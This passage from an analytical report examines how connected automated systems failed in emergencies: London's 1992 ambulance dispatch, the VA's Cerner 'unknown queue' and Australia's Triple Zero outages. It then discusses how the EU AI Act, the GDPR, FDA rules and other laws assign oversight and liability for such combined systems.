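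The new arrangements also made it "extremely difficult for staff to intervene and correct the system". Staff were sitting in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues with whom they used to solve problems, and had no paper record to compare with the screen. The same people had been correcting the same software's mistakes the week before, when they had the means to, which is strong evidence that human review depends on more than alertness.

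Managers had repeatedly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry team found no direct evidence of this. It thought a little misuse had probably occurred, but would have been only one of many causes. When the health secretary presented the findings to Parliament, she spoke of failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

### A crash that did less damage

South West Thames Regional Health Authority reported that the computer system "did what it had been designed to do" on 26 and 27 October. The software had known faults, two of them classed as severe, but the collapse came mainly from a design that could not tolerate ordinary errors.

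The system broke down on 4 November. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left some code in the system that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance got an order. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the screens froze. The backup server didn't take over because nobody had set it up to work with the printers the service was using by then.

This failure disrupted the service much less. It happened at a quiet time of night, and staff had already gone back to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. When the system stopped, they listened to the tapes to make sure they had every call, then continued on paper. They also knew at once that it had stopped, whereas a week earlier the screens had kept showing proposals that looked valid.

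Reports at the time said that the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union said that the computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry team said that only a coroner could decide whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service in any. The inquiry's findings therefore don't support the figure of 20, though they don't prove that nobody died because of the delays.

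The team still recommended automation. It wanted the service to start with call-taking, then add reliable vehicle positions, and only later let the software suggest ambulances to allocators. Eventually, call handlers might send an ambulance themselves if it was within, for example, ten minutes. This was almost the same rule as before, so the team's main objection was to using it before the information it depended on was reliable.

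### Orders that went nowhere

In London, the software sent the wrong ambulances. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, a new electronic record system left patients waiting for appointments that nobody was arranging.

The record came from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. Mann-Grandstaff hospital in Spokane, Washington, was the first to use it, on 24 October 2020. To order a scan or follow-up visit, a doctor chose the type of order and then picked a location from a list. Cerner had linked each type of order to certain locations, but the list also included unlinked locations. If the doctor picked one of those, the software showed the order as successful but put it in the "unknown queue", and the clinic that was supposed to see the patient did not receive it.

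The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's report *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) traces the discovery of the queue to a radiology technician. Patients had been asking about scans that nobody had scheduled, and four days after the record system went live, the technician reported a lost order. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders.

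By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone into the queue, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Hospital staff couldn't open the queue, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily list, and they cancelled and re-entered each order. They couldn't produce the list themselves until March 2022.

The department's own clinicians reviewed 1,286 cases and identified 149 in which the delay had harmed a patient.

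| Level of harm | Cases | How the department defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

Nearly two thirds of the 149 cases therefore involved no injury by the department's definition. But "minor" may understate the severity of some of these cases. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment, and had developed diabetic kidney disease by the time a new doctor saw them in April 2022.

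One of the two major cases concerned a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. A psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks, and the order went into the queue. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient was suicidal, called a crisis line and went into hospital. An appointment might not have prevented this, but it would have given the psychiatrist a chance to notice that the patient was getting worse.

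The 149 cases are about 12 per cent of those reviewed, but that percentage may not apply to all 11,000 orders. The inspector general did not independently check the department's data.

### A decision not to act

The psychiatrist had the authority to order an appointment for the veteran and did so. The scheduling staff would presumably have booked it if they had seen the order, but a default put the unmatched order where nobody at the hospital was looking. This had the same effect as refusing the appointment, although nobody had refused it.

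An omission like this is harder to correct than a refusal. A patient whose insurer denies a claim gets a notice and can appeal, but the veteran had nothing to appeal. The psychiatrist's screen showed a completed order, so even a careful doctor who checked it would have seen no sign of a problem. The department's older record system would have rejected an invalid order before the doctor could sign it.

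A leader in the department's health service compared the queue to a post office that stuffs undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them. The deputy secretary, Donald Remy, called the comparison inflammatory. In his reply to the draft report, he argued that the queue was a safety net for orders that would otherwise disappear, and that the failure was in not monitoring it. He also objected to counting the radiology orders, because they were for walk-in patients who didn't need appointments. The inspector general kept them in the count because radiology staff still had to deal with each one.

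The remaining 2,512 orders are enough to show a serious problem, even if Remy is right about radiology. He also has a good argument for keeping the queue. Every Cerner customer has one, which a Cerner manager said they "monitor and work through", and hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest told the department that they wanted to keep theirs. An order in a monitored queue is safer than one that vanishes. Warning the doctor immediately would be safer still, and the software began to do this in February 2022.

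The VA OIG agreed that the queue "functions as intended" and removed the word "dysfunction" from its report after the department objected. It still blamed the queue's design for harming patients. A component can meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification assumes that staff will monitor it and nobody has told them to.

It is unclear who should have told them. Cerner produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor both said they hadn't known about it. The inspector general recommended that VA review how Cerner had failed to inform the department. According to VA OIG's page on the recommendations, this one was closed as "not implemented" in September 2022. A second, to evaluate the queue and the repairs, was closed as implemented in February 2023.

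The VA and the inspector general disagreed about how many orders remained. In June 2022, a VA official told the inspector general that the queue held an average of 28 orders, but the inspector general's team had counted 522 that morning. One possible explanation, based on Remy's reply, is that the lower figure covered only Mann-Grandstaff, while the higher one covered six medical centres. The figures could both have been correct, but a manager who heard only the lower one would have thought that the problem was nearly over.

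### Triple Zero and the calls that never arrived

When someone in Australia dials 000, known as Triple Zero, from a mobile phone, their network carries the call to Telstra, the company that answers emergency calls for the whole country. Telstra then connects the caller to the police, fire or ambulance service in their state. If the caller's network isn't working, the phone is supposed to switch to a competitor's, which is called camping on.

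Each step depends on the others. Telstra can answer only the calls that reach it. A phone can use another network only if it is compatible with that network and recognises that its own can't carry the call.

In November 2023, an outage at Optus, another large phone company, stopped almost 2,700 people from reaching Triple Zero. Telstra told a Senate committee that the service had operated normally that day, while Optus said that many of its customers couldn't get through. Both statements could be true, because Telstra was describing the calls that reached the service. The Parliament of Australia's *Committee views and recommendations* concluded that neither company could see the whole problem, and that the lack of a single body with effective oversight was a clear threat to safety.

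A government review of the same outage recommended a custodian for the entire emergency call system. The government accepted this and set up a small unit in the communications department in March 2025. The Department of Infrastructure has released a briefing, with a deadline of 5 September, that asked the minister to seek approval for a law giving the custodian a formal role.

Thirteen days after that deadline, emergency calls failed again. According to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, which gives the department's account, a firewall upgrade at Optus around midnight on 18 September 2025 blocked more than 600 emergency calls in South Australia, the Northern Territory, Western Australia and parts of New South Wales. Optus told the department about the problem at 2.45 p.m., and seven minutes later it said that the problem was over and had affected up to ten calls. The department's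 information was so poor partly because Optus had emailed its outage notification to the wrong address, according to SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

Telstra didn't notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that the company told senators in a submission that its systems had "operated as intended", with no sign of missed or failed calls in its own network. Telstra saw no problem because the failed calls never reached it, much like the clinic that never received the psychiatrist's order.

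Telstra might be able to detect such a silence, but it would have to count calls separately by network and state. The 600 failed calls over about 14 hours averaged roughly 43 an hour, which could easily go unnoticed in a national total. If one network normally delivered 20 emergency calls an hour from a state, and calls came in independently, the chance of none arriving for half an hour in normal conditions would be about 1 in 22,000. Such a gap would be a good reason to phone the network. A partial failure would take longer to detect because some calls would still arrive.

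The fallback to other networks didn't connect all of these callers. Optus commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan source that blames private ownership for the failure, reports that she recommended further investigation of delays in the fallback, and adds that many callers didn't wait. Someone with a dying relative would understandably hang up on a silent phone, so a fallback that depends on callers waiting is weak.

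Accounts of the harm differ. Chisholm said the outage was linked to three deaths. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gives two deaths and more than 450 failed calls, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* gives four deaths. Saying that the outage was linked to deaths is also a weaker claim than saying it caused them, and the London inquiry rightly left questions of cause to coroners.

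### What the custodian can do, and what has happened since

Parliament passed the custodian law in October 2025. The outage sped up its passage, but the idea came from the 2023 failure, when two companies had each described their own part of the system and nobody could describe the rest. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2025-26* (2025), the custodian is the secretary of the communications department. The public therefore has a named official to question about the whole chain, although the secretary has many other duties and will presumably leave most of the work to the unit.

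The custodian's powers are mostly indirect. Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Bill 2025* (2025) lets the custodian ask the communications regulator, ACMA, to order phone companies and Telstra's call-answering service to provide information or take action. ACMA then decides whether to issue the order. This keeps enforcement with one agency, but during an outage the custodian, which monitors the system, must go through ACMA to compel a company to fix it.

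The same package of changes required companies to keep real-time registers of outages and raised the maximum penalty to A$30 million, according to Information Age's *Telcos face $30m fines for Triple Zero failures*. The custodian has also told senators that it might use its powers to make companies share information, according to iTnews' *Triple Zero Custodian might force telcos to share info*. Mandatory sharing would address the problem from 2023 most directly.

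Telstra's mobile network failed on 8 July 2026. IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'* reports that a software fault reset a server that supplies the exact time to the rest of the network, and parts of the network fell out of sync. Some emergency calls switched to other companies' networks, but others did not.

Telstra at first identified 333 failed or dropped emergency calls and tried to contact every caller. It learned by text or phone that 248 didn't need help and six did. It couldn't reach the other 79, so it asked the police to visit them. This was much better than telling the government that ten calls had failed, but the first count was again too low. Telstra later told the Senate that 604 calls had encountered an error, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a release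 by The Nationals, an opposition party.

During the outage, the custodian confirmed that some callers couldn't connect, while calls that did connect were reaching the state services. Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage* lists the custodian among the bodies investigating. These accounts show the custodian gathering and publishing information about the whole chain, which nobody did in 2023, but they don't mention it asking the regulator to issue any order.

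Another Optus outage later blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). This does not show that the custodian has failed, because networks will sometimes break whoever oversees them, and the law is only a year old. A fairer test is how quickly the custodian learns of a failure, and how soon somebody checks on the people who couldn't get through.

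On 30 July 2026, the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court over the 2025 outage, alleging 1,005 breaches with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 each, or about A$251 million in total. Optus has yet to respond to the allegations in court. In September, a Senate inquiry asked the government to consider taking over Triple Zero from Telstra, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

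### Who could see the problem and who could stop it

| | London, 26–27 October 1992 | Veterans' hospitals, from 2020 | Triple Zero, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the whole? | Nobody, once the paper had gone and the screens were wrong | Nobody: Cerner could see the queue, and doctors could see the patients | Nobody: Optus could see its network, and Telstra could see the calls that arrived |
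| Who could stop it? | Managers, by going back to paper | Cerner, by changing the list of locations, and hospital staff, by re-entering orders once they knew | Optus, by repairing its network |
| Did the parts work as specified? | Mostly, despite known faults | Yes, in the case of the queue | Telstra says its part did; the Optus upgrade and some fallback calls did not |

London's managers could stop the system most easily because their staff still knew how to work on paper. After ten years without using paper, the staff might have forgotten how. At Mann-Grandstaff, switching off the queue would not have helped, since the orders in it still had to reach a clinic. In Australia, the department could do little for the callers because it learned of the failure only when the failure was already ending.

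Patients and callers noticed some of these problems before the organisations did. In London, people rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and managers took the extra calls as a sign of a busy day. In Spokane, veterans asked about their scans, and a technician treated their questions as evidence of a fault in the system and reported it. A service could learn a lot by counting how often people ask about something staff believe is already arranged.

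The official accounts describe little or no machine learning in any of these systems. London's software compared distances and statuses, the veterans' record matched orders to locations, and the Australian outage began with a firewall. Connected tools can therefore end up making decisions in practice even when an engineer could write out all their rules. Machine learning may make a wrong output harder to explain, but replacing every learned model with fixed rules would not have got an ambulance to the right place or a psychiatrist's order to the right clinic.

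### What inquiries leave out

Because inquiries examine failures, they can make a common weakness look like a reliable cause. Suppose 100 services connect their tools and 63 of them never test the whole system. Three of those 63 fail badly, and none of the others do. Anyone who reads the three inquiry reports would find that testing was missing in every case, although 60 of the 63 untested services had no disaster. Testing is still worthwhile in this example, but someone relying on the reports alone would greatly overestimate the danger of not testing.

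Hindsight also makes warnings stand out. In London, most of the companies that considered bidding said the timetable was too tight, and an internal review in March 1992 called for a test of the radio system under full load. Customers had complained about Cerner's unknown queue on a help forum as early as 2014. These warnings came before the failures, but managers also receive many warnings about problems that never happen. London's staff and suppliers had logged 1,513 issue reports by 26 October, with 81 still open, and it was harder to know that morning which ones mattered most than it is in hindsight.

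The official reports contain a few useful comparisons. Other British ambulance services had introduced computers one stage at a time, proving each stage before they began the next, and other Cerner customers had people who checked the unknown queue. Neither inquiry measured how well those organisations did, so it would take a separate study to find out how much the extra care helped.

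## What laws and regulators require, and what they miss

Suppose an ambulance service in an EU country buys three tools from three suppliers and connects them. The first transcribes emergency calls. The second checks each transcript and the caller's location against the log of open incidents to see whether someone has already reported the emergency. The third uses the transcript and any matching incident record to suggest a priority to the call handler.

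One afternoon, the log contains a minor car crash with priority 3 and an ambulance on its way. About 100 metres from the crash, an uninvolved man collapses on the pavement. A passer-by rings to say that someone has collapsed near the accident. The transcript is accurate, but the matching tool links the call to the crash because the place and the word "accident" both fit. The urgency tool therefore suggests priority 3 and shows an ambulance already assigned. The call handler has other callers waiting and accepts the suggestion. The crew finds a shaken driver, and nobody looks for the man on the pavement.

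The connections caused this mistake, so the important legal question is whether anyone had a duty to check them.

### Which tools the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of tools that do and don't fall under point 5(d). Consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

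The urgency tool is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that listens to a live call, compares it with past calls and looks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles the Corti software in Copenhagen and Seattle. Another example is a tool that alerts a call handler to an urgent call in the queue but leaves the decision to her. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to approve the output.

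The transcription tool on its own is outside the category. According to the Commission, software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords helps the call handler evaluate the call but doesn't evaluate it itself. But in the father's call, the software also entered "indigestion" as the main complaint, which looks more like classifying the call than transcribing it.

The Commission gives no example of a matching tool. Sorting calls into new and known emergencies seems to be a kind of classification, but the supplier could try to use an exemption in Article 6(3) of the Act. It has four alternative grounds:

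- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The supplier could reasonably argue that its tool is exempt as a narrow procedural task, since the Act's examples of such tasks include detecting duplicates. But the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. It thinks a system that scores or ranks material, or labels some of it less useful, is probably doing more than a procedural task. A matching tool that only displayed "crash reported nearby" might therefore be exempt, while one that closed the call as a duplicate probably would not be.

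A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. The urgency tool probably does this, whereas the matching tool mostly compares places. The supplier itself assesses whether its system is exempt, although the authorities can challenge its assessment.

### The three tools as one system

Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission also treats several AI systems as a single system for classification if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose their exemption. In the invented call, the transcript and the match both feed the suggested priority, so the three tools would very probably make up one high-risk system. Horion, a lawyer, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that this closes off ways to avoid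 the rules by artificially splitting a system.

An exception covers separable parts, but the Commission limits it to functions that don't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. If the service also archived transcripts to train new staff, for example, the archive wouldn't become high-risk just because the transcripts came from the same calls.

This approach fits the problem well, but it covers only AI. The Act defines AI as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. A matching tool that followed one fixed rule, such as linking a logged crash to every call made within 200 metres of it, might not count. The rule that reserved an ambulance in the father's case and London's 1992 dispatch software might not count either. Replacing a learned matching model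 with a cruder fixed rule could therefore take that part of the system outside the Act without making the man on the pavement any safer.

The draft also excludes from the emergency category software that manages the network traffic of emergency calls, schedules medical appointments, or estimates recovery times to help a hospital manage beds. The Triple Zero failure and the veterans' lost orders involved the first two functions. Other parts of the Act might still apply, since critical digital infrastructure is a separate high-risk category. But the Commission excludes call-traffic software on the grounds that it is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes", which is hard to accept after 600 emergency calls failed to connect.

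### Who has to act for the combination

Under the Act, a provider supplies a system and has most of the duties, while a deployer uses it. A system's class depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the provider's sales material counts as evidence of that purpose. If the transcription company's brochure showed a call handler using transcripts to set priorities, a line in the contract excluding high-risk uses wouldn't be enough to keep the system out of the high-risk class.

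If the brochure was worded as carefully as the contract, the provider's duties may pass to someone else. Under the official text of *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. So does anyone who makes a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a third party could make the change. The new provider could therefore be the ambulance service or the contractor who connected the tools.

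Connecting a tool may not always change its purpose. The service didn't alter the transcription software, but where people used to read the transcripts, another program now uses them to set priorities. Classifying the three tools as one system doesn't determine who its provider is. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on providers' responsibilities, and for connected systems these could matter more than the guidelines on classification.

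A service that becomes the provider needs information from the original suppliers, which might include how often the transcription tool mishears people beside a busy road. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. However, this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious supplier will probably specify that, which would leave the ambulance service with the provider's duties but without this right to the information.

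Another paragraph of Article 25 partly fills the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and help the provider needs. But a supplier that doesn't want the extra work may refuse to sign, and suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt. The service is in a much stronger position if it asks for the agreement before buying the tool, when it can still choose another one.

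### Oversight, and the wait until December 2027

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

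The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a check or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. But a service would struggle to argue that a dispatcher with a 15-second timer can effectively oversee a proposal that takes 40 seconds to check. The law addresses this problem, though regulators would have to judge "effectively" by the actual timer and workload.

Certain deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is asking for comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to send their results to the authorities. The Act requires deployers to describe the processes in which they will use the system. That gives an ambulance service a good reason to describe the whole path of a call, including the fixed rules, but the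 service could also satisfy the requirement with a paragraph about the urgency tool that omits the match.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. If the urgency tool covers emergency calls and a hospital's triage tool counts as a medical device, the duties for the two tools could begin eight months apart, even if one feeds its output into the other.

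*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to show suppliers how to comply. By October 2026, one such standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The new dates are fixed, however. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies shouldn't expect another extension if the standards are late again.

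Systems already in use when the high-risk duties take effect are treated differently. If a private ambulance company connected its three tools in November 2027, the duties would apply only if the design later changed significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply eventually, and the Commission's May draft gave the deadline as 2 August 2030. This rule spares services from replacing working systems immediately, but it also encourages a company to connect its tools before the duties take effect and then leave them unchanged. If a repair to the matching tool counted as a significant change, the company would have a reason to delay the repair.

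The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in many regulated products is high-risk. A component that only improves efficiency, automation or convenience no longer counts. The provider defines the component's purpose. It might therefore describe a link between a patient monitor and the bed software as a way to save staff time, even though on the invented ward that link could determine who gets the last intensive care bed.

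### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. For years, an organisation could argue that an automated score was only preparation and that the decision came later, when a person used the score.

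The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used the score to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the borrower would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

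This reasoning is especially useful for connected tools because it also applies to automated steps that come before a person acts. If call handlers nearly always follow the urgency tool's suggestion, the suggestion could count as the decision about how long someone waits. The ambulance service would usually be responsible, since a supplier that only processes calls on the service's behalf doesn't decide why or how to use the data.

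But the court didn't define "strongly" with a number. It noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That could lead regulators to rely on how often reviewers override the score, even though a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate.

The ruling is harder to apply to the other two tools. An accurate transcript doesn't predict or evaluate anything about the patient. The match arguably has more effect on what happens, because it records a collapsed man as part of a minor crash, but it evaluates an incident more than a person. A lawyer could argue that the match and the score form one decision, but the SCHUFA case involved one score and one bank, so the court had no reason to consider a chain of scores.

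An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might help to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show that information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

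With an explanation like that, the daughter could have learned that the word "chest" in the transcript would have changed her father's priority from 3 to 1, though it would have come too late for him. The GDPR also gives people the right to ask for human intervention and to contest a decision, but those rights are much more useful to someone who wants a phone contract than to someone who is waiting for an ambulance and doesn't know that a score exists.

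The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the relevant provisions came into force in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The Act makes many automated decisions easier to justify, but it keeps stricter limits on those that use sensitive data, including health data, and still requires safeguards such as a way to contest a significant decision.

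This test suits the case of the call handler who accepted priority 3, because her click alone doesn't settle whether she was meaningfully involved. It is less clear what would. She could hear the caller and change the priority, but she could only have learned that the match was wrong by questioning him further. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely through regulations. A definition that covered time and access to evidence would be more useful than one that only required somebody to have the authority to say no.

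### Medical software in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the EU's high-risk class for emergency calls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
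- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is directly relevant to effective authority. The FDA's guidance treats time-critical uses as a problem because someone who has to act within seconds probably won't review the basis of a recommendation, even if the screen displays it clearly.

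The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version suggested that software offering one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, would usually be a device. Under the revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible where a list would only add bad options. But it makes the condition about independent review more important, because a clinician who sees only one recommendation has nothing to compare it with.

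If the three-tool call happened in an American city, the transcription tool would probably not count as a medical device, and neither would the matching tool, which manages a log. The urgency tool is harder to classify. The 2016 exclusion covers software for health professionals, so it may not cover a tool for dispatchers, who often have no clinical licence. But the FDA regulates the tool only if it is intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and a supplier may say it merely helps to send vehicles.

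The law wouldn't necessarily require anyone to assess the combination. When one product has several functions, the FDA can consider how the unregulated ones affect the safety of those it regulates. But three products that a city buys from three companies don't become one product when a contractor connects them. The FDA does regulate some connections, such as those of insulin devices. In most other cases, it would be up to the city to notice that an accurate transcript and a plausible match could produce a dangerous priority.

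### Doctors and denials in American states

State legislatures have paid more attention to health insurers, partly because of disputes like the one over nH Predict. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

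The words "any other source" cover a program, a coordinator who follows a program, and a colleague's summary, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by putting another person between the software and the doctor. Signing a batch of denials at one a second would clearly break the rule. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a doctor who spends seven minutes on a file and agrees with nearly every referral is deciding independently.

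Arizona's rule applies to denials, so it may not cover requests that lapse without a reply, like the 30 in the earlier example. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further and prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A lapse caused by an automatic demand for more information looks like a delay, although a court might disagree if the hospital had failed to answer.

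Neither law would necessarily have helped a patient like Gene Lokken, whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, and federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. Federal rules already require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or another suitable health professional review any denial made on medical grounds. The dispute over nH Predict is therefore more about whether the reviews were as independent as they were supposed to be than about a missing rule.

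### An Australian letter that wasn't a decision

In SCHUFA, the European court ruled that producing a score could itself be a decision, even though somebody else was supposed to use the score. An Australian court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), ruling that a letter a public office had already sent did not contain a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014, an official entered some details into a template, and the tax office's computer system produced a letter. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000 by the end of January and described the amount as including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to cancel it.

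Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the official hadn't considered whether to cancel the interest, so he had made no decision that could bind the office.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal meaning of a decision has to change as governments automate more of their work. In his view, people need to be able to rely on a letter that looks like a decision, and an office shouldn't be able to disown the letter later by showing that no official had thought about the matter. The majority's view protects the public from having to honour every computer error. But under that view, the less an official thinks before the computer acts, the harder it may be for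 a citizen to hold the office to the result.

Suppose the three-tool service were Australian, and its software texted the passer-by that an ambulance was coming for the man on the pavement, and the passer-by went home. If nobody had considered whether to send an ambulance, a court following *Pintarich* might conclude that the service never decided to send one. The case has limited force here because it concerned federal tax law, while Australian ambulance services operate under state law. An injured patient could also sue for negligence without proving that anyone made a decision.

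Parliament can solve this problem, and for some purposes it has. Several federal statutes treat the output of an approved computer program as the responsible official's own decision. In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by automated calculation, recommended reform, and the government consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their computer programs make or substantially help to make. A caller might learn from such a policy that an urgency tool exists, but she won't gain a right to have anyone test how it works with the matching tool.

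### Missing rules and rules that aren't working yet

In several places, the law would require somebody to act in the three-tool call, but the duty hasn't taken effect yet or depends on someone invoking it. Elsewhere, no rule clearly applies.

| Problem | Kind of problem | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the EU checks the combined tools | Duty not yet in force, and the guidelines are only a draft | The date of 2 December 2027 and a final text that keeps the rule on combinations |
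| A fixed rule makes the match | Gap in the AI Act | A duty that covers any automated step, whether or not it is AI |
| The transcription supplier ruled out high-risk use and won't share known faults | Gap in the duty to cooperate | A contract signed before purchase |
| A score in effect makes the decision | Existing duty under the GDPR, though callers may not know about the score | Regulators who check without waiting for a complaint |
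| A US tool gives a single recommendation | The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules in some cases | A change in FDA policy |
| A US city connects three separate products | Gap in most cases | A duty on whoever connects them |

A new law would do little about the fourth problem if nobody enforced it. Stricter enforcement can't help when the AI Act doesn't cover a fixed rule.

Liability is also unsettled. The European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) published a survey of its member states in November 2025, in which 50 of the 53 countries took part. Fewer than 10 per cent of them had liability standards for AI in health, which would establish who is responsible if an AI system makes a mistake or causes harm, and 86 per cent named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting AI.

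These government answers concern only standards written for AI, so patients in the other countries may still have a legal remedy. A patient can usually sue a careless hospital, whatever tools it used. But it is hard to prove which organisation was careless when the transcript was correct, the match plausible and the score reasonable, yet together they sent help to the wrong person.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to deal with this, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the supplier was careless. A court must consider how other products might foreseeably affect the product, including through a connection between them. The court can also presume a defect if the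 technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

That could help the man on the pavement. The supplier of the matching tool knew that other software would use its results, and could have foreseen that two emergencies might happen 100 metres apart. But the man's product claim would be weaker if each tool was reasonably safe for its intended use and the danger came from the way the ambulance service connected them. He would then probably have to rely on his country's negligence law and show that a careful service would have tested the connection first.

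## Ways to give a connected system an owner

In the father's case, nobody had authority over the connections between the five tools. An owner here is a person or organisation that is responsible for how the tools work together and can change or disconnect them. The strongest working example of clear responsibility for connections is a system that people with diabetes wear.

### Three devices and one dose of insulin

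Type 1 diabetes leaves people with little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much can lower a person's glucose so far that they lose consciousness.

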